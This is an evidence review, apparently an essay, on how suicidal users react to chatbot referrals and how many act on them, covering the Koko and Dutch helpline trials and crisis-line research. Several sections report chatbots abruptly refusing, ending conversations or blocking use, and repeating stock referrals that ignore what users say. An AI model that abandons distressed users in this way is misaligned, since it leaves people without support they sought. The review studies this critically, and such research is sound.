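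No published experiment seems to have shown people in a suicidal crisis differently worded chatbot referrals and compared their reactions. The nearest is *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which tested refusals in general. It found that the form of a refusal affected how users perceived it more than anything else did, and that users preferred partial compliance, in which the model does some of what they asked. But the participants played an assigned role and read single replies generated in advance. The experiment is decent evidence that delivery affects how people feel about a refusal, but it didn't test which words would persuade a suicidal person to call someone.

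### Hearing the same advice again

The frustrated respondent in Ajmani and colleagues' survey objected to how often the chatbot said to call a helpline. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found more generally that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the conversation reaches a dead end, and the user either escalates or leaves.

Rephrasing the referral each time would make the repetition less obvious, but the user would still notice that the chatbot was ignoring their answer. When someone says they don't want to talk to a stranger, they give a reason the chatbot could address, and recommending the same crisis line a tenth time doesn't address it. The audit by Nepal and colleagues showed that chatbots hardly ever ask what is putting the user off. Changing how the chatbot responds to a "no" would therefore do more to fix the repetition than rewording the referral.

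Suggesting human help once may not be enough. People in crisis can change their minds, and a chatbot that never raises the subject again will miss it when they do. Nepal and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

### Losing the conversation

A hard stop cuts users off from the chatbot they came to talk to. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* reports that when the safety system of Clare, a mental health chatbot, detects suicidality or severe distress, it directs the user to crisis lines and blocks further use. The developers deliberately set the system to flag too many messages rather than too few, and human moderators review the flags, so some users who are in no danger may also lose access until a moderator corrects the mistake.

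Several of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed described a refusal as a loss. One became angry and sad and felt as if he was losing a friend. Another understood that the refusal was a safety measure but still felt that nobody could help. U1 uses chatbots partly to save her limited energy for the people she can see. She said that losing ChatGPT wouldn't give her a full social life and would only leave her more alone.

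In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) proposed the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm that might result when a chatbot, following its safety rules, abruptly ends an emotionally charged conversation, especially without a transition. The harm is "secondary" because it comes from the safeguard rather than the original problem.

Ni and Yang suggest that a scripted referral can make users less willing to seek help, whether from a chatbot or from a person. In their account, a user confides in a chatbot that seems endlessly understanding and begins to feel safe with it. Then a safeguard replaces the chatbot's usual replies with a stock message, and the user feels rejected or ashamed when they most need steadiness. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist suddenly ending treatment without preparing the client, which professional ethics forbids as abandonment.

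Abrupt refusal secondary harm is a conceptual proposal, and nobody has measured it. Ni and Yang's central example is one anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, and they say they aren't making definitive causal claims. The effect would be hard to isolate because safeguards mostly interrupt people who are already distressed and might have felt worse later anyway. The last step in the proposed mechanism, where the user becomes less willing to seek help from people, matters most for judging referrals but has the least evidence.

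Ni and Yang call for randomised trials of an alternative they designed, in which the chatbot explains its limits early, acknowledges the user's feelings and offers a choice of next steps. They want those trials to check for a cost as well, namely whether a gentler ending keeps people in dangerous conversations for longer. (Ni founded an organisation that works on AI in education and mental health, though the paper doesn't promote a product.)

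Judd and colleagues raise a similar worry about a less explicit way of ending a conversation. In their tests, the model became less inviting as signs of risk accumulated, and they suggest this might make a user feel dismissed. They didn't measure how its replies affected anyone in distress.

Kinder wording can soften an abrupt end to a conversation, but the user still loses the conversation. Only letting them keep talking fully solves this, and most leading models now do. In Nepal and colleagues' audit, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue in at least 82% of their replies after the simulated user had declined help. The exceptions were Grok 4.7 (26%) and two Gemini Flash models (about 1%).

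A model can stay in the conversation and still refer the user to outside help. GPT-5.6 Luna offered to continue in 95% of those replies and urged outside help in 94%. Doing both addresses the complaint about abandonment, although users who hate repetition might not like it.

### Distrust of the service

Some users would reject even a well-worded referral because they don't want what it leads to. U1, one of six users Tang and colleagues interviewed, gave three reasons for avoiding 988. She feared for her privacy, she worried that a call could bring police to the door for a welfare check, and the service had checked her location during an earlier contact. Of the six, the paper quotes only her as objecting to crisis lines on these grounds.

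Saltz and Leibowicz heard that fear of involuntary hospitalisation keeps some people from calling crisis lines. They also heard that unwanted rescue, in which police or an ambulance come without the person's consent, is especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence.

*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* is a small 2024 study of a tool that encourages people at risk of suicide to use crisis services. Participants could give more than one reason for not using a crisis line in future. Forty-nine said it wouldn't help, and 17 chose "no police". The 25 who had called a crisis line rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average, and the 16 who had texted one rated it at 1.2. These scores are very low, but people who found a crisis line useful and recovered would be less likely to end up in a study like this.

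If the police do sometimes come, a chatbot can't honestly promise that they won't. It can give accurate information about how often they come, which would help users whose fears are exaggerated. For users whose fears come from experience, the chatbot would need to offer a different service, or the existing one would have to change.

Some apparent distrust may be a poor match between the person and the service. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports a survey of more than 4,600 people, most of whom had seen messages on social media pointing them to sources of help. About half felt that these sources weren't relevant to them. Asked what would make them more likely to seek or accept help, 80% of those who answered chose being able to text or message instead of calling, 57% chose help specific to their area, and 46% chose the option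 of having someone contact them. A chatbot could act on the first two preferences today by suggesting a text service or a local one first. The third requires more than a referral, because someone at the service has to contact the person.

### Why clinicians still want a referral

The professionals whom Tang and colleagues interviewed mostly supported referring users to human care, though they knew it could feel like rejection. One said that just giving a crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Another thought that a person who already felt hopeless would conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. They still supported referral because a chatbot's replies are unpredictable and nobody knows how a person in crisis will interpret them. One psychologist reasoned that any reply might go wrong, so a chatbot should choose the one that directs the person to a human.

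In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, other therapists complained that the chatbots weren't directive enough in a crisis and didn't assess risk properly. They also noticed that some chatbots gave phone numbers without a link, so the user would have to type them in.

I don't think clinicians and users disagree as much as this suggests. The clinicians mostly defend involving a person, while the users mostly object to how the chatbot does it. A chatbot can tell a user directly to call someone and still stay in the conversation, ask what is stopping them, and avoid explaining options an adult already knows about, such as seeing a doctor. The real conflict is between clinicians and users like U1, who don't want the service at all.

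Referrals made by human clinicians cause anger too. A clinician in Tang and colleagues' study said that when she has to escalate a client's suicidal intent, the client often feels betrayed and may vow to tell her nothing more. Her experience suggests that anger alone doesn't show that a referral was wrong. However, she can rebuild trust in later sessions, and most chatbots have no way to do that.

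### Users who were glad of the referral

The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help, and wished he had listened sooner. He said he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. A user who lives hours from either might have kept resenting the advice.

One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because talking to it calmed them enough to phone their regular therapist in the morning. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help someone reach a person, but the respondent credited the conversation and didn't mention a referral.

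In the social media survey, 34% of respondents said that they had contacted one of the professional sources of help, compared with none in Ajmani and colleagues' study. But the survey figure includes contact at any time, and the messages may not have prompted it. Only about a fifth thought that such a message would stop them searching for self-harm content.

Tang and colleagues' survey also provides weak evidence that refusals look better with time. They showed users and professionals examples of refusals and asked them to rate the effects on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. The average rating was 3.5 for the first few hours and 4.1 for the longer term. Overall, users gave an average of 3.6 and professionals 4.1. These differences are small compared with the spread of answers, and participants were guessing at the long-term effects of conversations that mostly weren't their own. But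 the examples came from news stories and Reddit threads, where bad experiences are over-represented, so a near-neutral average is better than one might expect.

If first reactions do soften, surveying users straight after a referral will make referrals look worse than they are. Such a survey would have recorded the man's anger but missed his later gratitude. To test referrals fairly, researchers would need to follow users for some weeks and ask whether they contacted anyone, as well as whether they liked being told to.

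## How many people act on a referral

OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, but no AI company appears to have published figures on how many users act on a referral. Crisis lines don't seem to have published how many of their callers were referred by a chatbot, either.

The best evidence comes from experiments on older products. In the experiment on the product most like a chatbot, between 16% and 40% of the people who saw a plain list of crisis services said they had tried one. The range is wide because most participants didn't answer the follow-up question.

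### The Koko trial

Koko is an online peer-support network whose users write short posts about stressful situations and help each other see them differently. In 2017 it ran mainly inside messaging apps, where a scripted bot called KokoBot guided people through the process. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether KokoBot could get more people to use crisis services by reducing barriers to using them.

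Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app as they joined. About 29,300 of them wrote a post. A classifier screened each post, and human moderators decided the uncertain cases. Together they flagged 1,580 users as possibly at risk of serious, imminent physical harm, and these users made up the trial. Koko didn't record their ages, but the average age in a separate survey of its users that year was 18.

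All 1,580 participants saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group then carried on using the app. KokoBot asked the treatment group to be honest about how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely". Those people also carried on using the app. The others saw a menu of five common reasons for not using a crisis service. Tapping a reason brought up a two- or three-sentence message that treated the worry as understandable and corrected any misconception behind it. For example, someone who feared a visit from the police could read that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

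Five hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Of the 652 people who answered, 39.8% of the control group and 48.9% of the treatment group said yes, which is one extra person using a service for every 11 offered barrier reduction. The result was statistically significant but imprecise. The true relative increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 46%.

The other 928 people never answered the follow-up. If none of them used a service, uptake was 16.1% in the control group and 20.5% in the treatment group, or one extra person for every 23. The true figures are probably between these and the rates among people who answered. People who ignored the list were probably also more likely to ignore the follow-up, but it would be surprising if none of the 928 had contacted a service. Jaroszewski and colleagues found no clear initial differences between people who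 answered and people who didn't, though those at high risk were slightly less likely to answer.

People's intentions only loosely predicted what they did. Among those who had said they were very likely to use a service, 69% reported using one, compared with 43% of those who had been reluctant. Koko didn't ask the control group how likely they were to use a service. If that group had the same share of willing people, and those people used services at the same rate, then about 32% of its reluctant members used one. Barrier reduction would then have raised uptake among reluctant people by about 12 percentage points.

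The trial's main weakness is that it relied on self-reports. About a third of the 1,580 told Koko that they weren't in crisis, either because it had misread their post or because they had been writing about someone else. Yet at follow-up, 41% of those who said Koko had misread their post and 48% of those who said they had been writing about someone else reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues infer that some of the denials may have been untrue. That is possible, since someone might deny a crisis for fear of the police. But some people may also have answered yes after only opening a link, because the question asked whether they had "tried" any of the resources.

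In the control group, 14.4% of those who answered named a crisis text line and 4.6% a suicide hotline. Another 17.4% were counted under unknown services, so only 19% definitely reported contacting a text line or hotline. Robert Morris, one of the three researchers, also co-founded Koko, which sells safety services to social networks.

### The Dutch helpline trial

The Dutch national suicide prevention helpline, 113, offers an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 3,800 people complete it each month. About 70% of them have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial, inspired by Koko's, that tried to persuade more of them to do so.

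The researchers recruited people aged 16 or over who had severe suicidal thoughts and weren't already very likely to contact the helpline. They randomly assigned 1,222 of them to two groups and asked everyone why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. The control group then read the helpline's general advice. The treatment group read advice written for the reason they had chosen, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. Both groups then saw two buttons, one to leave and one to go to the helpline.

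Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the treatment group and 35.7% of the control group chose the helpline. This small difference could easily be due to chance. If we count everyone who dropped out as not using the link, the figures are 20.0% and 23.5%. A large benefit is unlikely, since the researchers estimate that barrier reduction probably raised the rate by no more than about four percentage points and may have lowered it.

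Barrier reduction did make people say they were more likely to contact the helpline in future. The treatment group averaged 2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.55 in the control group. The helpline is anonymous, so Van der Burgt and colleagues couldn't check whether any participants called later. Several of the researchers work for 113, which funded the trial, so they had no obvious reason to play down a success.

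### Why the two trials disagree

One possible explanation is timing. Koko's users typically reported what they had done over the previous eleven hours, whereas the Dutch study recorded what people clicked immediately. Someone who needed an evening to work up the courage to call would be counted as acting on the referral in Koko's data but not in the Dutch data. The rise in stated likelihood among the Dutch participants could be an early sign of these later calls.

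It could equally mean that barrier reduction changes what people say more easily than what they do. In that case, part of the effect Koko found isn't real. Clicks on a link are much harder to exaggerate than self-reports, and the bot had just encouraged people in the treatment group to use a service, so some may have given the answer that seemed expected.

The control groups also differed. KokoBot asked only its treatment group about their willingness to use a service, so that trial tested the question and the reassuring messages together. In the Netherlands, both groups had to name what was putting them off, so the trial tested only the tailored reply. Both results make sense if most of the benefit comes from being asked. The Koko data weakly support this, since people's use of services didn't depend on which barriers they had read about or how many.

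Some reasons are also easier to answer than others. Koko's designers chose barriers that a few sentences of fact could address. They left out one of the most common, people's belief that they aren't in danger and can cope alone, because the bot couldn't know whether that belief was wrong and might sound dismissive. In the Dutch trial, 27% of participants said their problems weren't serious enough and 12% said they would rather solve them alone. A quote from a friendly counsellor may not do much to change either view.

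The results also conflict less than they seem to, because a relative improvement of about 3% to 11% would fall within both trials' margins of error. Reducing barriers may therefore make people slightly more likely to make contact.

The layout of the Dutch trial may have mattered more than its text. About a third of the people who finished used the link to the helpline, whichever advice they had read, while fewer than 10% of ordinary test-takers even open the contact page. Volunteers may be more open to help, although the trial excluded people who were already very likely to make contact. Perhaps having to choose between two buttons, one to leave and one to go to the helpline, prompted people who would otherwise have closed the page. If so, a chatbot might gain more from a prominent button than from a better argument. This is a guess, because everyone in the trial saw both buttons. The researchers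 also didn't know how many of those who clicked went on to talk to a counsellor.

### Social media, search adverts and a practice call

The largest reported effect comes from another experiment involving Koko, with users whom social media platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023, *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*) randomly gave these users either the 988 hotline or an "enhanced" response that took about a minute. In the enhanced group, 78.0% reported using the resources they received, compared with 38.6% of the hotline group. The enhanced group also reported a larger fall in hopelessness ten minutes later.

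The figure for the plain hotline is very close to the 39.8% in the first Koko trial, which suggests that the rate is consistently about two in five among Koko users who respond to a follow-up. The increase to 78% is harder to accept. It is more than four times the gain in the earlier trial, it again depends on self-report, and Morris was again one of the researchers. "Using the resources" may also mean something less than talking to a counsellor. Cohen and colleagues do show that a better response can take as little as a minute, which weakens the argument that people in crisis won't engage with anything longer than a phone number.

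Search adverts have produced far lower rates. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a 16-day campaign in 2019 that advertised an American crisis line to people searching for suicide-related terms. Google showed the advert 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times and made 101 calls, equal to 15% of clicks and 0.6% of showings.

The advert's 0.6% isn't the share of suicidal people who will call, because one person can see an advert several times, many people who search for such terms aren't suicidal, and some may have called from the crisis banner that Google often shows above the results. Koko messaged individuals in response to something they had written. A chatbot's reply is more like Koko's message, but if a company counted every banner it displayed, its measured uptake could be as low as the advert's.

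Onie and colleagues also ran a campaign in Australia in 2022 that sent people to a website with personal stories, calming activities and links to services. They counted about 23% of clicks as successes, but spending more than two minutes on the site was enough to count, so the figure doesn't measure uptake.

Few studies have looked at the banners themselves. Onie and colleagues cite reports that the banners sometimes increased calls to the American hotline by 10%. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) examined searches in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and found no sign that the notices changed what people searched for afterwards. Among people who clicked on a notice, 38.6% later made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't click, a difference that could be due to chance. Cheng and Yom-Tov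 had no data on calls, so some people may have called the helpline and still searched again.

The most intensive method uses a human therapist. Ilgen, Price and colleagues (2022), in *Encouraging the use of the Veterans Crisis Line among high-risk Veterans*, recruited 307 American veterans who had recently been in hospital for a suicidal crisis and hadn't contacted the veterans' line in the past year. In the intervention group, a therapist explained the service, discussed what the veteran thought about using it, and then called the line with them as practice. The comparison group got the same information about the line and some encouragement to use it, but no practice call.

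Over the following year, veterans who had made the practice call were less likely to report suicidal behaviour, including attempts, which is a more important outcome than a click. This doesn't establish that they used the crisis line more, because talking through a past crisis in the session might help someone who never calls again. The trial's main outcome was the number of times veterans said they had contacted the line, according to a copy of its registration in trials.co's *Crisis Line Facilitation (CLF)*. Bornheimer, Lapidos and colleagues (2026) are adapting the session for people with schizophrenia. Their paper, *Preparing an Intervention to Increase Engagement with the 988 Suicide and Crisis*, says the session makes people more comfortable and confident about calling and reduces reported suicide attempts, but doesn't list more calls among its benefits.

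A chatbot could explain what happens on a call or offer to stay in the conversation while the user makes one. No one knows whether this would work as well as having a therapist in the room.

The table sets out the rates from the studies that measured immediate or self-reported use.

| Setting | What counted as use | Standard referral | With extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koko, people who answered | Saying they had tried a service | 39.8% | 48.9% |
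| Koko, non-responders as non-users | Same | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Dutch helpline, people who finished | Clicking a link to the helpline | 35.7% | 33.1% |
| Dutch helpline, dropouts as non-users | Same | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| Social media users sent to Koko | Saying they had used the resources | 38.6% | 78.0% |
| American search adverts | Calls per showing of the advert | 0.6% | Not tested |

### Why people decline

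Reluctant users on Koko could choose more than one reason. The most common was "I just want to chat", chosen by 53.1%, while 42.5% didn't want anyone to call the police, 30.7% felt that their thoughts were too intense, 19.7% didn't trust professionals and 13.7% had no phone.

Wanting to chat is probably even more common among people who confide in an AI system, since they came to chat. The simulated user in the audit by Nepal and colleagues gave much the same reason for declining help. It would help to tell these users, and people without a phone line, that many crisis services also work by text. But a chatbot that is always available and pleasant to talk to may reduce people's motivation to contact anyone else.

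Koko's message about how rarely the police come is unlikely to reassure people whose fear comes from experience. In interviews by Bornheimer and colleagues, staff at a community mental health service said that some clients with psychosis had strong memories of police involvement and of being restrained in hospital. One staff member also pointed out that the signs advertising 988 don't explain what happens when someone calls.

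Some people may turn down help because they are suicidal, a pattern called help negation. Researchers have proposed that suicidal thoughts, and the distress that comes with them, distort thinking, make useful memories harder to recall and strengthen the urge to avoid things. These effects would make the person worse at solving problems, which in turn would lead them to refuse help.

The trials offer only weak support for the idea that people in the most danger are the most likely to refuse. On Koko, people's willingness to use a service was not clearly related to suicidal thoughts or level of risk. In the Dutch trial, people with more severe thoughts used the link about as often as the others, though everyone in it was above the threshold for severe suicidal ideation. Among people shown the Australian adverts, those whose searches expressed suicidal thoughts or intent clicked less often than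 those whose searches suggested lower risk (3.5% compared with 5.1%). But the higher-risk people who clicked were more likely to engage with the site, so about 1.1% of each group ended up engaging. None of these studies included people who avoid such apps and websites altogether, and help negation may be strongest among them.

A person who declines a crisis line may still accept other help. *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024* reports that 8.9% of adults had a mental health crisis in the past year, and that 72.6% of them sought help. Of those who did, 53.2% went to a health care provider, 39.8% went to family or friends, and 17.5% contacted 988. Roughly one in eight of all adults who had a crisis therefore contacted 988. The chatbot users whom Ajmani and colleagues surveyed likewise turned to professionals and people they knew rather than to crisis lines. A measure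 based on calls to 988 would count a chatbot's referral as a failure even if it persuaded someone to go to a family member for help.

### What might happen to 1,000 people

The Koko results allow a rough estimate of how many people given a referral end up talking to a counsellor. Suppose 1,000 people like Koko's users see a list of crisis services, and a counsellor answers 90% of those who try one. The 90% is an assumption, since answer rates vary between services.

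| Step | If non-responders did nothing | If non-responders acted like responders |
|---|---|---|
| See the list | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Try a service after a plain list | about 160 | about 400 |
| Reach a counsellor after a plain list | about 145 | about 360 |
| Try a service after barrier reduction | about 205 | about 490 |
| Reach a counsellor after barrier reduction | about 185 | about 440 |

On either assumption, well over half of the people who see a plain list don't reach a counsellor. Most of those who don't reach one never contact the service, so answering every contact would get only 15 to 40 more people through. Barrier reduction would add 40 to 80 if it worked as well as it appeared to on Koko, but might add nobody if the Dutch result is closer to the truth.

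The lower estimate could be lower still. If we count only contacts where the person named a crisis text line or suicide hotline, and assume that non-responders did nothing, about 77 people in 1,000 made contact and about 70 reached a counsellor. These figures are probably too low, because some of the people whose service was unknown must have used a text line or hotline.

The share of people who act on a chatbot's referral could be higher or lower than any of these figures. Koko's bot offered five prepared answers, while a modern chatbot can respond to whatever reason someone gives and come back to the subject later. But Koko's users were mostly young, and in the Dutch trial younger people were more likely to use the link. Koko was also already connecting its users with other people, whereas some chatbot users turned to AI because they didn't want to burden anyone. A company's figure would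 also depend on how many of its referrals go to people who aren't in danger and have no reason to call.

AI companies could fairly easily measure how many people act on a referral. They could count how many users tap a button to call or text a crisis line, although this would miss people who dial from another phone and include those who hang up before anyone answers. Crisis lines could also ask callers what led them to get in touch, which would catch some of the people the tap count misses. Neither method would require identifying users.

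Companies could also compare referrals by randomly assigning users to different versions, as Koko did. If uptake were 16%, a trial would need about 22,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 17%. OpenAI estimates that it has around a million such users a week, so it could recruit enough people within days. Consent is the harder problem. The only consent Koko's users gave to research was accepting its terms and conditions, and Jaroszewski and colleagues leave open how much a company should tell people in distress about experiments on the help it offers them.

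## Whether crisis lines help the people who reach them

Most people who get through to a crisis line are less distressed at the end than at the start. It is much less certain how much of that improvement the counsellor causes, how long it lasts and whether it prevents deaths. Some calls go badly. In about 1% of calls to the 988 Lifeline, the counsellor sends emergency services to someone without their consent.

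### What a counsellor does

A counsellor usually starts by listening to the person explain what has happened and checking that they have understood it. The counsellor also has to assess risk. According to *The Problem with 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024), 988 Lifeline counsellors must ask everyone who calls, texts or chats whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. If either answer is yes, the counsellor assesses the person's desire to die, their intent, their capability to act, and the "buffers" in their life, such as people who could support them.

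The counsellor and caller then make a safety plan, a short list of the signs that a crisis is building, what has helped the caller through earlier ones, and whom to contact if that doesn't work. Some centres also call back over the following days. In *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, counsellors said that they follow up when they can, but that time limits on calls, and callers who are intoxicated or won't engage, make it harder to give the support they would like to.

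If the counsellor thinks someone is about to act and can't agree a safer plan with them, the rules require a call to emergency services.

### Why there are so few trials

No ethics committee would let researchers run the most informative experiment, which would be to answer a randomly chosen half of callers and leave the rest unanswered. Many callers are also anonymous, so researchers can't trace them afterwards. Studies often leave out the people in most danger because a counsellor can't stop to ask them for consent.

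Suicide is also too rare for a trial of ordinary size to reliably detect an effect on deaths. Suppose that 90 in every 100,000 callers would die by suicide within a year if nobody answered. A trial would need about 240,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 25% reduction in those deaths.

The research on crisis lines is mostly weak. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and May 2018. Most of them got a 4 on the Oxford scale, which runs from 1 for the strongest designs to 5 for the weakest. Only two were randomised trials, and the reviewers judged that about 80% of the studies had a high risk of bias. They concluded that high-quality evidence was lacking, but they still supported keeping and expanding crisis lines.

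They rated just one study as having a low risk of bias. In it, Chan and colleagues matched the records of a telephone helpline for older people in Hong Kong against coroners' records, and found that its users died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of other older people. But people at high risk are more likely to use a helpline, so the difference mainly reflects who calls. The comparison can't show whether those callers would have done better or worse without the service.

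### The trial of counsellor training

The strongest evidence that counsellors make a difference comes from a trial that randomised their training instead of their callers. Gould and colleagues randomly assigned 17 American Lifeline centres to receive Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) earlier or later. Monitors listened in on 1,507 calls from suicidal people in 2008 and 2009 without knowing which counsellors had taken the course.

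Callers were more likely to seem less suicidal by the end of the call if their counsellor had ASIST training (odds ratio 1.74). For example, if half of the other counsellors' callers seemed less suicidal, about 64% of the trained counsellors' callers would. The trained counsellors' callers also seemed less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful, though these differences were smaller.

The trial suggests that it matters who answers a call, which it wouldn't if calls helped only by giving people time to calm down. But the trial didn't compare a call with no call, so it can't show how much a typical call helps, and the monitors judged callers' moods only until the call ended.

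Trained counsellors were more likely to explore callers' reasons for living and their mixed feelings about dying. They weren't more likely to ask about suicide plans, intent or earlier attempts, so the benefit probably came from better conversations rather than more thorough risk assessment.

Not every training course has this effect. In the Netherlands, Janssen and colleagues compared chat counsellors trained in motivational interviewing, a way of drawing out a person's own reasons for change, with counsellors who worked as usual. Visitors improved by similar amounts in both groups, according to *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies by Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (September 2026).

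The other randomised trial in the review by Hoffberg and colleagues adds little. It compared four kinds of support for people who had called a crisis line because they were worried about a suicidal man. Callers in all four groups reported that the men had fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts afterwards, but the trial had no group without support, many participants dropped out, and the published tables contained errors.

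### How callers feel before and after

Most other studies measure callers' distress at the start and end of a call. Kalafat and colleagues studied 1,617 people who called American crisis lines in 2003 and 2004 in a crisis but not suicidal. Their distress, anxiety and hopelessness fell during the call. The researchers reached about half of them again, on average 13 days later, and found that these feelings had fallen further, although 11.7% of those reached reported suicidal thoughts since the call. In a companion study of 1,085 suicidal callers, Gould and colleagues found that suicidal feelings also eased during the call.

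These studies have no comparison group, which is a serious problem because people tend to ring when they feel worst. Many would have felt somewhat better an hour later without the call, and more would have a fortnight later. The further improvement after the call could therefore be a lasting benefit of the conversation or ordinary recovery. Losing half the callers before the follow-up could also have distorted the results, but perhaps not in the obvious direction, because the callers Kalafat's team reached again had been more overwhelmed than the others.

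Average scores can also improve while many callers stay the same. In Quebec, Mishara and colleagues rated the suicidal urgency of 1,206 callers on a scale from thinking about suicide without a plan to having decided to die within a day. Average urgency fell by a statistically significant amount, but urgency fell in only 16% of calls, stayed the same in 76% and rose in 7.8%. Some of the callers who didn't change were probably already near the bottom of the scale. In an Australian study of 100 recorded calls to a children's helpline, suicidal thoughts eased on average, but 14% of callers were still suicidal at the end.

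Spahn and colleagues are more confident. They found nine studies of phone lines and seven of text-based services, and they describe the evidence for both as robust. Callers' distress fell in places as different as Lebanon and Taiwan, where one study covered 63,696 callers, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the reviewers didn't grade the studies' quality, and repeating a before-and-after design in another country doesn't add the comparison group these studies lack.

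The results for follow-up calls are promising, but they too lack a control group. Of 550 Lifeline callers who received them, 79.6% told Gould and colleagues that the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. Their view deserves some weight, but nobody can observe what they would have done without the calls, and the survey couldn't include anyone who had died.

### Text and chat lines

Chatbot users might well prefer to type, but until recently there was little research on crisis lines that let them. Hoffberg and colleagues found three studies of chat lines and none of text lines.

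The largest study since then covered 13,130 people who used the American Lifeline's chat service and filled in a survey. Among those who had been suicidal, two-thirds found the chat helpful and 45% said they were less suicidal by the end. People who left without answering the survey may have been helped less. In a Canadian study of 146 people who texted a crisis line, 78% said they were less upset and 54% felt more able to cope.

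Crisis lines look less helpful in transcripts than in surveys. In the Netherlands, Mokkenstorm and colleagues rated 526 crisis chats from 2013. They judged that 20.2% of visitors seemed to feel better by the end and 33.1% didn't, and they couldn't tell for the rest. They thought the results were comparable to those of phone lines, which is plausible given the mixed results from Quebec.

A forum where suicidal people supported one another did worse. Of 106 users who answered a survey, 35% felt better after using it, 53% felt no different and 12% felt worse. Although the forum was moderated, 22% said other people's posts had distressed them. This is one small study, but it is a reason for a chatbot to refer someone in danger to a counsellor before a peer forum.

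### A song with a phone number for a title

Two studies looked for changes in deaths after millions of Americans heard about the Lifeline. The first was about "1-800-273-8255", a 2017 song by the rapper Logic named after the Lifeline's old number. In the song, a suicidal caller decides to live.

Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2021) examined the 34 days when Logic's song "1-800-273-8255" drew the most attention, after its release and performances at two awards shows. The Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected, an increase of 6.9%. There were also an estimated 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5%, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 453.

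That would be one fewer death for every 40 extra calls, which seems to be more than the calls alone could explain. Even at the bottom of the range, it would be one for every 275. If the fall was real, the song probably also helped people who never called, by showing someone getting through a crisis. A chatbot that only refers users to a crisis line gives them a phone number but no such example.

### Suicides after the launch of 988

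The second study concerns the launch of 988, which replaced the ten-digit number in July 2022. Patel, Liu and Jena published it in *JAMA* in April 2026. They used deaths since 1999 to project how many suicides there would have been without the change, and compared the projection with the deaths that occurred. From July 2022 to December 2024, 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide, which was 4,372 fewer than projected, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). (Some press reports, including Shastri's *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026), wrongly give the age range as 15 to 23.)

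| Group | Rise in answered calls | Suicides below projection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 34, whole country | Not given | 11.0% | 8.7% to 13.1% |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states with the largest rise in calls | 146.2% | 18.2% | 15.2% to 21.1% |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states with the smallest rise in calls | 23.6% | 10.6% | 7.9% to 13.2% |
| Ages 65 and over | Not given | 4.5% | 1.8% to 7.1% |

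Patel and colleagues checked their result against England, which didn't change its crisis line in those years, and found no similar fall among young people there. Cancer deaths, which a crisis line can't affect, didn't depart from their projection. The result also held when the researchers left the pandemic years out of the baseline.

Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) reports that the suicide rate in this age group rose from about 11 per 100,000 people in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022, then fell to about 15. The 11% figure depends on assuming that the earlier rise would have continued.

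Patel told Harvard Gazette that the effect at first appeared slight across all ages, and that the large drop emerged when the researchers broke the figures down by age. Searching through subgroups makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance. But the confidence interval is far from zero, and there was a good reason to look at young people, since adults under 30 took up the new number most.

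The comparison between states is weaker than it looks, because suicides fell 10.6% below projection even where calls rose by only 23.6%. A straight line through the two groups of states implies that a state with no rise in calls would still have had about 9% fewer suicides than projected. Two points are a crude basis for a line, and the first extra calls may do the most good. Still, the pattern suggests that something other than the extra calls caused much of the fall.

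The states in between don't fit the pattern either. The ten high-uptake states, which include New York, Virginia and Indiana, hold about a sixth of the country's population. For the national figure to be as low as 11.0%, suicides in the middle thirty states must have fallen by less than in the ten with the lowest uptake. If lives saved rose steadily with calls, suicides would have fallen by more in the middle states. This isn't conclusive, because the state and national projections may not add up exactly.

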